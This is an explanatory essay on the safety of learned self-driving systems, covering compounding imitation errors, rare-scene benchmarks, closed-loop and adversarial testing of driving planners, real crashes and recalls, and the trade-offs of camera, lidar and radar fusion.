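Suppose a planner drives for *T* steps and chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations that the human driver also got into. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be ε*T*. But one error can put the car somewhere the human driver never was, and in the worst case the planner then gets every remaining step wrong. Early errors do the most harm because more steps follow them. Adding up the wrong steps in this worst case gives an expected total of about ε*T*²/2, and Ross and Bagnell's general upper bound also grows with the square of *T*.

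A planner that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong would take 0.03 wrong steps on average over 30 seconds if its errors were independent, compared with about 4.5 in the worst case. Over a minute, the figures are 0.06 and about 18. Doubling the driving time doubles the number of independent errors but roughly quadruples the worst case.

Real planners usually do much better than this, since a car that is slightly off-centre in its lane is still in a familiar position and can steer back. As a remedy, Ross and Bagnell also proposed training the model over several rounds in which it does more and more of the driving, so that it gets examples of what to do in the situations its own errors create. Reinforcement learning in a simulator has a similar effect. Compounding error is therefore a serious objection to training only by copying recorded driving, but not to learned driving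 in general.

### Right answers from the wrong cues

The planner that Keskar and colleagues tested with blank images relied on the car's recent motion instead of the cameras. Perception models can rely on incidental cues too. Koopman's team found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or construction zones.

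Such errors arise because training rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. If nearly everything yellow in the recordings is a road sign, a model that relies on colour will score about as well as one that relies on shape. The difference appears only in unusual cases, such as when a child in a yellow raincoat walks into the road. Earlier test scores may not reveal the problem, because the test recordings usually come from the same conditions as the training data.

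Koopman's 2018 slides show detection failures that depended on the surroundings, including a person missed next to a light pole and another missed in front of a dark vehicle. Blur and haze also caused significant problems. The slides also include an older experiment in which researchers altered pictures of a car and a bus so slightly that Koopman has to magnify the difference to show it, yet neural networks no longer recognised either vehicle.

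Once engineers know about a false link, they can correct it with more varied data, such as by adding people in yellow raincoats or changing the colours of clothing in existing images. Finding the link before it causes a crash is harder. Koopman's Hologram tool adds a modest amount of noise to ordinary driving video and checks for detections that fail as a result. This can reveal weaknesses without anyone labelling the video, but only if the relevant objects appear in it.

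### High confidence in unfamiliar scenes

A car could deal with many new situations by slowing down or requesting help, but first it has to detect that something is unfamiliar. Koopman says this detection problem is far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases.

One reason lies in how many classifiers produce their probabilities. The network gives each category *k* a score *z*_k, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

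*p*_k = e^(*z*_k) / Σ e^(*z*_j)

The probabilities always add up to 100% across the categories the network knows, and there is no category for "none of these" unless engineers add one. If the scores are 2 for a vehicle and 0 for both a pedestrian and a sign, the vehicle gets a probability of 79%. If a strange object has extreme features that double the scores, that probability rises to 96%. The probability reflects how far the leading category's score is ahead of the others, which may have nothing to do with how closely the object resembles the training examples.

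Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, describes a crash with a related cause in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). In March 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its model had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the rear of the bus would be. The model had also rejected lidar data that correctly detected the bus.

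Engineers can detect unfamiliar inputs by running several models and treating disagreement as a warning, or by measuring how far a scene lies from the training data. Such detectors must very rarely raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. At ten checks a second, a detector that wrongly flagged one check in 10,000 would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If engineers make it less sensitive, it will also miss more of the unfamiliar scenes it is meant to catch.

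### Whether learned systems lack understanding

Cummings makes the stronger claim most clearly. She argues that driving networks and language models both make statistical estimates from past data, and that neither can "understand" a situation, its context or the unobserved factors a person would consider. In her view, such estimates cannot replace judgment when information is missing.

Koopman gives an example of the judgment at issue. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle. He might have driven between them, but something seemed odd, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. He had probably never seen this before, but he could work out what might explain the dog's posture and what would happen if he drove on.

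Cummings's best evidence is a crash in June 2022. A Cruise robotaxi was turning left across an intersection when it braked hard and stopped halfway through. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The oncoming car went straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both.

The forecast ignored a physical limit on how sharply a car can turn at speed. A car turning at speed *v* on a curve of radius *r* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. At 40 mph, a 10-metre curve would require more than 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity), while ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide roughly 1 g. Cruise's model evidently had not learned this limit well enough to apply it in that situation, but engineers could rule out such forecasts with a short piece of code, without building a new kind of intelligence. The crash is good evidence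 against trusting learned forecasts without a check, but weaker evidence that no learned system could make the right forecast.

In testimony to the California Senate, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), Cummings called computer vision "a very unreliable technology". She warned that automated cars still brake for things that aren't there, known as phantom braking. There is plenty of evidence of this. Her 2023 article cites a letter from NHTSA to Tesla about 758 complaints, and reports that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human drivers.

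Waymo's later figures do not fit that last comparison. Its cars had about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers would have had. The figures cover only injury crashes at one company, whose cars also carry lidar and radar. Even so, they suggest that using learned models does not inevitably lead to a high rate of rear-end collisions.

The word "understanding" makes the stronger claim difficult to test. According to Axios, companies such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems that they say can reason like humans. Other models, such as HERMES and Alpamayo-R1, write out an explanation before they choose a path. A plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model would reason correctly about a cable leash. But a planner doesn't need a full human understanding of dogs to slow down for one in the road.

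In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks says he thinks Waymo has a chance of succeeding and calls the rate of human intervention the key metric, because it will determine profitability. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he writes that Waymo's cars are supported by customer agents who take reports of problems, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who close doors that passengers have left open.

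Koopman regards the use of remote staff as an admission by the industry that training can't cover every edge case. That is only partly fair, because interventions for an open door have little to do with pattern recognition, and a car that asks for confirmation might have made the right choice anyway. Waymo, for example, says it introduced checks at dark traffic lights "out of an abundance of caution". But the intervention rate measures how often a car cannot resolve a situation alone, which crash rates do not. If larger models cope better with unfamiliar events, Waymo should need fewer interventions per mile even as it expands into new cities.

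## What tests and repeated repairs show about rare situations

If rare failures come mainly from a shortage of examples, planners should fail less often in unusual scenes as data and models grow, and a repair for one scene should help in similar ones. If they come from the limits of pattern recognition, a repair should help mostly in the cases engineers trained on. Researchers have tested both predictions, though mainly on recorded or simulated driving.

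### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

HERMES and the planner by Keskar and colleagues both used Waymo's public set of rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo assembled it. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recorded driving, automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles that looked unusual, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. That is ten times the frequency Keskar and colleagues quote.

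The finished set has 4,021 segments, 2,037 of them for training. The filters searched for kinds of events that engineers had listed beforehand, such as animals, flooded roads and cyclists losing control. The 0.03% rate therefore covers only listed events, and nobody knows the rate for unlisted surprises.

Human raters gave three possible paths in each scene a score from 0 to 10. A planner's path earns the score *s* of a rated path if it stays within a set distance of it, and less if it strays further:

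score = *s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

Here *d* is the deviation divided by the allowed distance. At about 25 mph or more, the allowed distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road. A path that strays twice as far as allowed keeps only a tenth of the score, subject to a minimum of 4. A planner that drives straight on where every rated path turns right therefore still gets a 4.

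Training on the rare scenes raised a simple planner's score from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more camera views raised it to 7.30, and sampling several candidate paths raised it to 7.39. Training on rare scenes helped about as much as adding camera views. There were so few training segments that these results don't show what a hundred times as many would do.

The rater score is better than the older measure, the distance from the path the human drove. In its supplement, *WOD-E2E* (2026) simulates a car following each rated path while other road users react to it. The path with the best rater score was also the best in simulation 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the distance measure.

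A planned path can score highly and still be dangerous. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether a planner's path added any threat that the human driver's path did not, using 151 of Waymo's scenes. They tested two leading planners, Poutine, which they reconstructed themselves, and RAP. Poutine's paths added a threat in 65% of scenes and RAP's in 51%. Among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% added a threat.

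The annotators were told to flag every plausible risk, so these figures are not crash rates. About half of Poutine's flagged paths involved poor-quality driving rather than a likely collision. Paths with a collision threat made up 17% of Poutine's total and 9% of RAP's.

The two planners also tended to do badly in the same scenes. In 73% of the scenes where at least one planner's path added a threat, both planners' paths did. If the planners failed independently at these rates, the overlap would be about 40%, so some scenes seem to be hard for quite different designs.

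### Good reasoning followed by the wrong action

Some newer planners write out their reasoning before choosing a path, which should help in a scene unlike any in the training data. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenes they recorded over two years. The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather.

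A program compared the steering and acceleration that each model described in its text with the path the model then planned. Depending on the model, the steering, the acceleration or both did not match in 50% to 97% of scenes. For example, a model might write that the right side of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, then plan to go straight ahead at the same speed.

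Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the written actions into paths. They scored these paths and the ones the driving models had planned directly, from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. For eight of the ten driving models, the written actions scored higher on average. The exceptions were Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners in the test, whose planned paths scored higher.

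Alpamayo 2's explanations had little influence on the paths it planned. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path, the model's score hardly changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. Turning the reasoning into nonsense did only moderate harm. CLAP's developers had similarly found that correct written warnings did not improve their planners.

This result is a problem for both views. Most of the models could describe a better response than the one they planned, so they did not simply lack the relevant knowledge. But training had not taught them to use that knowledge to steer and brake, and a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the car will drive sensibly.

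The comparison between versions is more encouraging for the view that larger models and more data will help. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06, up from 4.69 for Alpamayo 1.5, and its average distance from the expert's path fell from 3.30 to 2.51 metres. Neither version had trained on these scenes. The best conventional planner scored 3.52. AutoVLA, which also writes out its reasoning, scored only 3.13, so reasoning did not guarantee an advantage. A score of 5 is still low, at the bottom of the range for a path that follows the right route at the wrong speed.

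### Consistency on unfamiliar roads

Engineers can train a driving model to act consistently with its own written analysis. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses a small network to estimate how complex a scene is. In simple scenes the planner chooses an action at once, and in complex ones it first fills in a structured analysis. A rule-based program checks the analysis against the action. If the analysis mentions a red light for the car's lane, for example, the action must be to stop. Reinforcement learning rewards the planner for passing these checks.

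The training raised the share of complex scenes that passed every check from 62.15% to 97.20% on test scenes from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues then tested the trained planner on six sets of rare scenes from other sources.

| Measure | Familiar source | Outside scenes, average | Rain or snow | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and action consistent | 97.20% | 85.18% | 80.92% | 78.84% |
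| Correct action | 80.14% | 65.47% | 59.72% | 56.88% |
| Complex scenes treated as simple | 6.65% | 25.10% | 33.76% | 38.62% |

Consistency carried over better than correct driving did. A planner that misreads a sign can write down the misreading, act on it, and still pass the consistency check. The last row may matter more, because the planner skipped the careful analysis in a quarter of the complex outside scenes. Bad visibility and small signs at the edge of the image made scenes look simpler than they were.

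Each outside set has only about 100 scenes, so the figures for rain and signs could be off by ten points either way. The drop in the average, however, is too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues give outside scores only for the finished planner, so their results don't show how much of the improvement from training carried over to the outside scenes. The planner also chose only general actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and never had to drive a path.

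### Adding one dangerous car

Another kind of test starts with an ordinary scene and makes it dangerous. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 city scenes, each 20 seconds long. Its program picks another car in the scene and searches for a path that brings that car close to the automated car without a collision, for example by cutting in. It then generates video of the changed scene for six cameras. The program keeps only scenes in which a car following the original human driver's path would stay safe, so every remaining scene has a safe solution.

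Generated video might confuse a planner for reasons unrelated to danger, so as a control, the researchers ran the ordinary scenes through the same video generator. The table shows how often the planned path hit something, averaged over three seconds.

| Planner | Real video | Generated video, ordinary traffic | Generated video, dangerous car |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
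| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The generator itself had little effect on collisions, but the dangerous car made them roughly 7 to 19 times as frequent as in the control. In one scene, UniAD did not give way to a car that was overtaking it on the right. It had predicted that the other car would turn right, probably because cars in the right-hand lane usually did so in the training data. Many scenes that caused one planner to fail also caused others to fail.

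The search is designed to find failures, so these figures don't predict crash rates on real roads. They do show that a system with a low collision rate on ordinary recordings can have a much higher one after a single car's path is changed.

### Why replaying a recording can hide a failure

Challenger shares a weakness with most of the tests above, which is that the automated car never follows the path the planner proposes. Instead, the next images come from the car's recorded position or from where the generator placed it.

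Small errors cannot build up in a replay. If a planner steers slightly towards a parked truck, the next image still comes from the human driver's safe position, not from closer to the truck.

A replay can also make a planner seem to react to a hazard when it is merely continuing the car's recent motion. If the human driver had begun to brake for the hazard, that motion already includes the braking. Other road users in a replay don't react to the automated car, so the test cannot show whether a driver would brake for it or hit it.

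An interactive test, which engineers call closed-loop testing, lets the planner's actions change what happens next. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, built a simulator that repeats four steps:

1. It generates the camera images for the car's current position.
2. The planner proposes a path.
3. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A model of the car's motion moves the car, and the cycle starts again.

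The researchers put another vehicle in the car's way. It may stand still in the lane, approach head-on or cross from the side, and without any reaction the two will collide after about four seconds. A planner gets 5 points for avoiding the collision. If it collides, it gets

4 × max(0, 1 − *v*_i / *v*_r)

where *v*_i is the speed of impact and *v*_r the speed of impact if the car had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

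UniAD and VAD did well on ordinary replays but failed badly in these tests, even though they had detected the other vehicle. Pretraining on large amounts of video did not solve the problem. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports that its driving model scored 2.38 out of 5 in the head-on scenarios and describes this as the best result so far.

NeuroNCAP is only partly interactive, because the other vehicle follows a set course and does not respond to the automated car. It also has no pedestrians, because its image generator can handle only rigid objects.

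### Repairing a planner with 50 dangerous scenes

If a shortage of dangerous examples causes these collisions, training on such examples should reduce them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

They first checked why the planners crashed in NeuroNCAP. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, and 95.8% of SparseDrive's, the planner had detected the other vehicle. DiffusionDrive handled stationary vehicles well but crashed in about half of the side and head-on scenarios. The fault was in planning, so the researchers left perception alone and retrained only the planning part:

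1. They copied that part and gave it the positions of road users directly, which avoided the cost of generating video at every attempt.
2. A program searched for steering and acceleration that would bring another car into this particular planner's path. It had to find attacks with different timing and from different angles.
3. A second program calculated a safe escape for each attack. It rejected the 15% of attacks from which no car could escape after a one-second delay.
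4. The researchers generated video of 50 scenes and trained the planner on them, mixed with ordinary driving.

They compared this with three other ways of making 50 training scenes. The table shows the collision rate in NeuroNCAP.

| Training scenes added | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from the car's own small errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
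| Scenes made by Challenger's method | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on fifty well-chosen scenes cut SparseDrive's collisions by more than half and DiffusionDrive's by almost half, with little change in ordinary driving. This is good evidence that a shortage of the right examples caused many of the failures. It is also evidence against the strongest version of the pattern-recognition critique, because the planners learned responses that worked in scenes they had not trained on.

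But the repair carried over better to SparseDrive than to DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive kept 12.3 points of its 15.8-point improvement when it trained on attacks designed for DiffusionDrive, while DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of 18.3 points when it trained on attacks designed for SparseDrive. A company that replaces its planner may therefore need to search for failures again, because the dangerous scenes it collected for the old planner may not cover the new one's weaknesses.

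The clearest example of a misleading replay test comes from training on scenes like Challenger's. This training cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate in Challenger's own replay test from 1.67% to 0.63%, the best result of any method, but its collision rate in the interactive test rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.8%. The planner had learned to follow a recorded driver who does not react to the dangerous car. Following that driver scores well in a replay but does not help when the planner has to avoid the dangerous car.

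Even after the best repair, DiffusionDrive still crashed in nearly a fifth of the tests, and its result varied by several points between training runs. Every attack and every test involved a single misbehaving car. The experiment shows that a repair can carry over from one traffic conflict to another, but not that practice with aggressive drivers would help with a flooded underpass, a police officer's hand signals or a pedestrian.

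### A repair on real roads: stopped school buses

Driving systems rarely encounter stopped school buses, but the rule for them is simple, and every developer knows it in advance. Drivers must generally stop when the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In December 2025, Waymo filed a software recall because its cars could drive past such buses.

Waymo's remedy was an update to the driving software, which it had installed across the affected fleet by November 17, before it filed the recall. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It said at least five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into the Austin incidents.

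So at least one attempted repair failed to remove a fault that Waymo knew about, in a situation with a standard appearance and a clear rule. This supports the critics' doubts about repairing rare failures one at a time, but it is weaker evidence about why the repair failed. The cars may not have recognised the signals, or they may have recognised them and wrongly judged that they could proceed. An update that fixes one of these faults may leave the other.

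The count also omits how often the cars encountered stopped buses. Five illegal passes in 50 encounters would mean that the update had largely failed, while five in 5,000 would mean that the cars nearly always stopped. To judge the remedy, NHTSA would need the number of encounters and violations before and after each software version. The same is true of Waymo's repeated entries into construction zones.

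### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these experiments tracks failures on new kinds of events across several generations of a planner. The comparison of Alpamayo 1.5 with Alpamayo 2 comes closest, but it covers only two versions and uses recordings.

Waymo's public challenge keeps the answers to its test scenes hidden and allows each team six submissions every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a planner to the test. However, it ranks planners by their average score over 11 published types of scene. A better test would keep whole types of event secret and report the failure rate for each type separately.

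An outside body could keep the scenes secret and run each new planner through them in an interactive simulator. If more data and larger models are enough, each new generation of planners should fail less often, even on types of event that the developers never trained for. If the critics are right, failures should fall on familiar types but stay roughly level on the secret ones. Each type would need many scenes, because reliably telling a 10% failure rate from a 5% one takes more than 400 per planner, or fewer if both planners face the same scenes.

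The same body could test repairs. After an update for school buses, it would test the system on buses of other designs, at night, in rain and on the far side of a wide road. It would then test a related case not mentioned in the update, such as a crossing guard with a stop sign. Developers would have to disclose enough about their training data to show that the secret events were new to the planner. That may be the hardest condition to meet for a fleet that records millions of miles a week.

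## The case for more sensors, and the camera-only reply

Many of the planners in these tests had detected the hazard and still responded badly. In other failures, the sensors do not supply the information, as when Tesla's cameras failed to detect white trucks against a bright sky.

The case for more sensors is that cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions. Lidar can still measure the distance to a stopped truck when low sun blinds a camera, and if dust blocks both, radar can often still detect the truck. Waymo's cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Tesla's current cars have eight exterior cameras.

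The argument goes back to two desert races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant, Sandstorm, had cameras, lidar and radar but covered only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course, so having all three sensors was not enough. A year later Stanley completed a 132-mile course with the same kinds of sensor. Miller attributes Stanley's success to its ability to fuse their data. For example, when dust from a vehicle ahead obscured the camera and lidar, the radar could still detect metal obstacles. General progress must also explain part of the difference, since five vehicles finished that year.

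### How light and weather affect each sensor

A camera pixel collects light for a fraction of a second and can register only a limited amount. When the sun is in view, the pixels around it reach that limit and the image loses all detail there. A shorter exposure prevents this but leaves the shadows too dark.

Darkness causes a different problem, because light arrives in separate photons and the number reaching a pixel varies at random. A pixel that collects *N* photons on average has a typical error of √*N*, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. If a dark cat reflects 10% less light than the asphalt behind it, the difference is ten times the error at 10,000 photons but only equal to it at 100. Software can reduce the error by averaging over neighbouring pixels and successive images, but a small animal covers few pixels. Yeniçağ reports that Elon Musk has acknowledged that small,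 dark animals on grey asphalt are hard for Tesla's cars to detect at night.

Cameras also have to estimate distance indirectly. One method compares the views from two cameras, and its error is

distance error = *Z*² × *e* / (*f* × *B*)

where *Z* is the distance, *e* the error in matching the two images, *f* the focal length in pixels and *B* the gap between the cameras. With a gap of 30 cm, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the estimate is off by about 1 metre at 50 metres and 4 metres at 100. Lidar times a pulse's return trip instead, and its error is usually a few centimetres at either distance.

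Fog weakens the light that reaches both cameras and lidar. Meteorologists define visibility *V* as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength, so the share that survives a distance *d* is about e^(−3*d*/*V*). Light from an object crosses the fog once to reach a camera, but a lidar pulse crosses it twice. The table applies the formula to an object 50 metres away.

| Visibility | Light that reaches the camera | Lidar pulse that survives the round trip |
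|---|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 89% | 79% |
| 500 m | 74% | 55% |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% |

Waymo's *A fog blog* describes a visibility of 500 metres as very foggy and one of 1,300 metres as not looking foggy at all. By this calculation, fog that looks thick to a driver removes less than half of either sensor's signal at ordinary city distances. The losses become severe in much denser fog.

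The scattered light also brightens the whole camera image and reduces contrast, and droplets close to a lidar can reflect enough of the pulse to register as an object. Raindrops and snowflakes produce scattered false points, which software has to filter out without deleting real obstacles. Fog can also leave droplets on the sensors, so Waymo uses water-repellent films, wipers and puffs of air to keep them clear.

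Radar works much better in fog because its waves are too long for the droplets to scatter much. A typical car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. Large raindrops are about as wide as the wavelength, so heavy rain does weaken the signal somewhat, and Miller slightly overstates radar's advantage in calling it "serenely unaffected" by rain and snow.

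Radar's main weakness is coarse angular resolution. The smallest angle it can separate is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For an antenna 10 cm wide, that is about 2.2 degrees, or nearly 4 metres (about the width of a lane) at a distance of 100 metres. Such a radar can detect a large metal object without showing whether it is in the car's lane or beside it.

Radar can separate objects by speed, because motion towards or away from it changes the frequency of the reflected wave. A moving truck stands out from its surroundings, but a stopped one doesn't, since it approaches the car at the same speed as the guardrail and the sign overhead. Older driver-assistance systems therefore often ignored stationary radar reflections to avoid braking for bridges. Newer imaging radars have finer resolution. Waymo calls its own unmatched but gives no figure.

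### Why the depth of standing water is hard to measure

The beam from a lidar two metres above the road hits a water surface 30 metres ahead at an angle of less than four degrees. At that angle, about two-thirds of the light bounces onward, away from the car, according to the standard equations for reflection. The rest enters the water, which absorbs some of it, and little returns to the sensor. Lidar data therefore often have a gap where the water is. Wet black asphalt can leave a similar gap.

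When a camera views water on the road from far away, it receives a reflection of the sky or the buildings beyond. From ten metres away, the surface reflects only about 30% of the light, so more of the image comes from below it. But that is too close for a car at 40 mph to stop, since it needs about 23 metres on a dry road even if it brakes hard and without delay. If the water is muddy, the camera can't show the bottom from any distance.

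Radar doesn't help with depth either, because its waves penetrate less than a millimetre of water. So muddy water can look the same to all three sensors whether it is five centimetres deep or 60.

A car could estimate the water's depth from a detailed map. If its sensors locate the edge of the water, the map gives the height of the road there, which should also be the height of the water surface. Subtracting the height of the lowest mapped point of the road gives the greatest depth. On a 2% slope, misplacing the edge by five metres changes the answer by 10 centimetres, which is enough to matter. The method also fails if the water has washed the road away or if the edge is out of view. Water up to the wheel hubs of other cars is a rougher clue to its depth.

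Tesla claims progress on this with cameras alone. The release notes for version 15 of its driver-assistance software, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list improved "avoidance of deep standing water" but don't give the depth at which the car should stop or how accurately it estimates depth. In the notes, Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that Tesla has not explained how it calculated this.

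### What each way of combining sensors loses

Engineers can fuse the raw data before any network interprets them. A simple version projects each lidar point onto the camera image and gives the point the colour it lands on. This preserves faint evidence from both sensors, but it discards most of the image, because the image has far more pixels than the lidar has points. It also depends on precise alignment and timing. If a sensor's mounting is off by half a degree, the data are off by 44 centimetres at 50 metres. If one sensor lags by a twentieth of a second, a car closing at 30 metres a second appears in two places 1.5 metres apart.

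Many newer systems fuse learned features instead. A separate network turns each sensor's data into a grid of numbers covering the same area from above, and another network combines the grids. This lets engineers mix sensors with very different outputs. But the network has to estimate the distance of camera features to place them on the grid, so a distance error puts a pedestrian in the wrong cell. Engineers also can't read the combined grid directly, which makes it hard to trace a mistake to one sensor.

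The simplest way to fuse sensors is to combine finished detections. Each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and another program merges the lists. Engineers can inspect every list, and if one sensor fails, the others still work. But the merging program lacks the evidence behind each list. If the camera software and the lidar software each find weak signs of the same pedestrian, both may leave the pedestrian out, even though the combined evidence would have justified braking.

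Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance to many carmakers, keeps the data from different sensors separate for even longer. Miller reports that Mobileye's robotaxi design has one subsystem that can drive using cameras alone and another that can drive using lidar and radar.

The appeal of this design depends on the two subsystems failing independently. Suppose each misses one hazard in 10,000. If the misses are unrelated, both miss the same hazard once in 100 million. If 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as snow covering the whole car, both miss about one in a million, which is 100 times as often. The number of sensors therefore matters less than how much their failures overlap.

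### When a fused system loses a sensor

Most driving data come from good weather, so researchers first had to collect data in bad weather. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020) introduced an early and influential dataset, recorded over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar and radar. The paper trained a detector only on clear weather and tested it in fog and snow. The detector gave more weight to whichever sensor was supplying more information at that moment, so it did not need examples of every kind of fog.

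A fused network doesn't automatically learn to do this. Training favors whatever reduces the error fastest, and lidar supplies distances directly, so a network can come to depend on lidar and learn little about using images. *MetaBEV* (2023) showed how severe this dependence can be on nuScenes, the public collection of city driving scenes. Without lidar, a leading fused detector called BEVFusion scored roughly 35 points lower, out of 100, than MetaBEV, a network designed to handle missing sensors. MetaBEV still scored about 69 with lidar but no cameras.

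So a car with two kinds of sensor can rely on just one. BEVFusion's cameras worked throughout the test, but it could make little use of them on their own.

One remedy is to hide a sensor at random during training, so that the network learns to work with each one alone. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) goes further with a detector that has three separate decoders, one for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. A small network selects among them for each possible object. If glare affects only the left side of the scene, the detector can use lidar there and both sensors elsewhere.

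Contradictory data are harder to handle than missing data. Software can easily recognise a blank image or a dead lidar, but a wrong reading may look as valid as a right one. Another lidar would probably not have helped in the 2023 Cruise bus crash, because the system had already rejected correct lidar data.

### The camera-only reply

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued in 2019 that a car has to solve vision anyway, because people designed signs, lane markings and traffic lights for human eyes. He called lidar a crutch that gives a false sense of progress. He has a point, because lidar and radar cannot read the colour of a traffic light. If a car's cameras fail completely, its other sensors may help it stop safely, but they can't replace the cameras for the rest of the trip.

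Karpathy added that people drive without lasers. Miller replies that human eyes have separate cells for dim light, and that drivers also use hearing and their sense of motion. He also thinks matching human drivers is too low a goal. A higher goal is a reason to want more than cameras, but it doesn't show that cameras can't match human drivers.

Cost was a stronger argument for relying on cameras alone in 2019 than it is now. Miller estimates that a Waymo car then carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. But the price of one maker's lidar fell from about $75,000 in 2007 to around $500 by 2020 at production volumes, and industry projections suggest that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, will add $2,000 to $3,000 per car by 2030.

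Cheap hardware also makes it easier to collect more data. By 2019, Tesla had collected data from over a billion miles that customers drove with Autopilot on, compared with about 10 million miles for Waymo. Scaling experiments by Baniodeh and colleagues support the idea that more driving data improves a planner. But more images don't restore detail that glare has erased, and cars with other sensors can also record large amounts of data.

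Adding sensors raises the problem of what the car should do when they disagree. Radar may detect something stationary ahead while the cameras show a clear road. The radar may have picked up a bridge, or the cameras may have missed a truck in the glare. If engineers let either sensor trigger the brakes, the car will brake for every false alarm from both. If radar gave one false alarm every 1,000 miles and the cameras gave one every 2,000, the car would brake for nothing about every 670 miles. If engineers instead require both sensors to agree, the car won't brake for an obstacle that either one misses.

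Removing the radar ends its conflicts with the cameras but also loses its correct warnings. Removal makes sense if the radar is so coarse that most of these conflicts are false alarms, which may well have been true of older units, but it makes less sense if the radar can tell a truck from a bridge. Engineers can also weight the radar according to conditions, more heavily in fog and less heavily under a bridge. A disagreement between the sensors can itself be a reason to slow down, even before the software has determined which one is right.

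Crash records don't settle whether more sensors make a car safer. Miller contrasts Waymo's low crash rates with Tesla's robotaxi trial in Austin, where cars were in three crashes in roughly the first 7,000 miles. Three crashes are too few for a firm rate, since they are consistent with anything from about one crash every 800 miles to one every 11,000. The two companies also differ in their software, maps and experience, so even a precise comparison would not show how much the sensors contributed.

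### What US investigators have found about Tesla's cameras

The clearest evidence on cameras in poor visibility comes from an investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Miller writes that Tesla quietly returned radar to some cars in late 2023, but NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes FSD as relying "exclusively" on cameras to detect the road ahead. NHTSA's account is safer to rely on because the agency had reviewed Tesla's documents, even if some cars have radar.

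NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It has since identified nine, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

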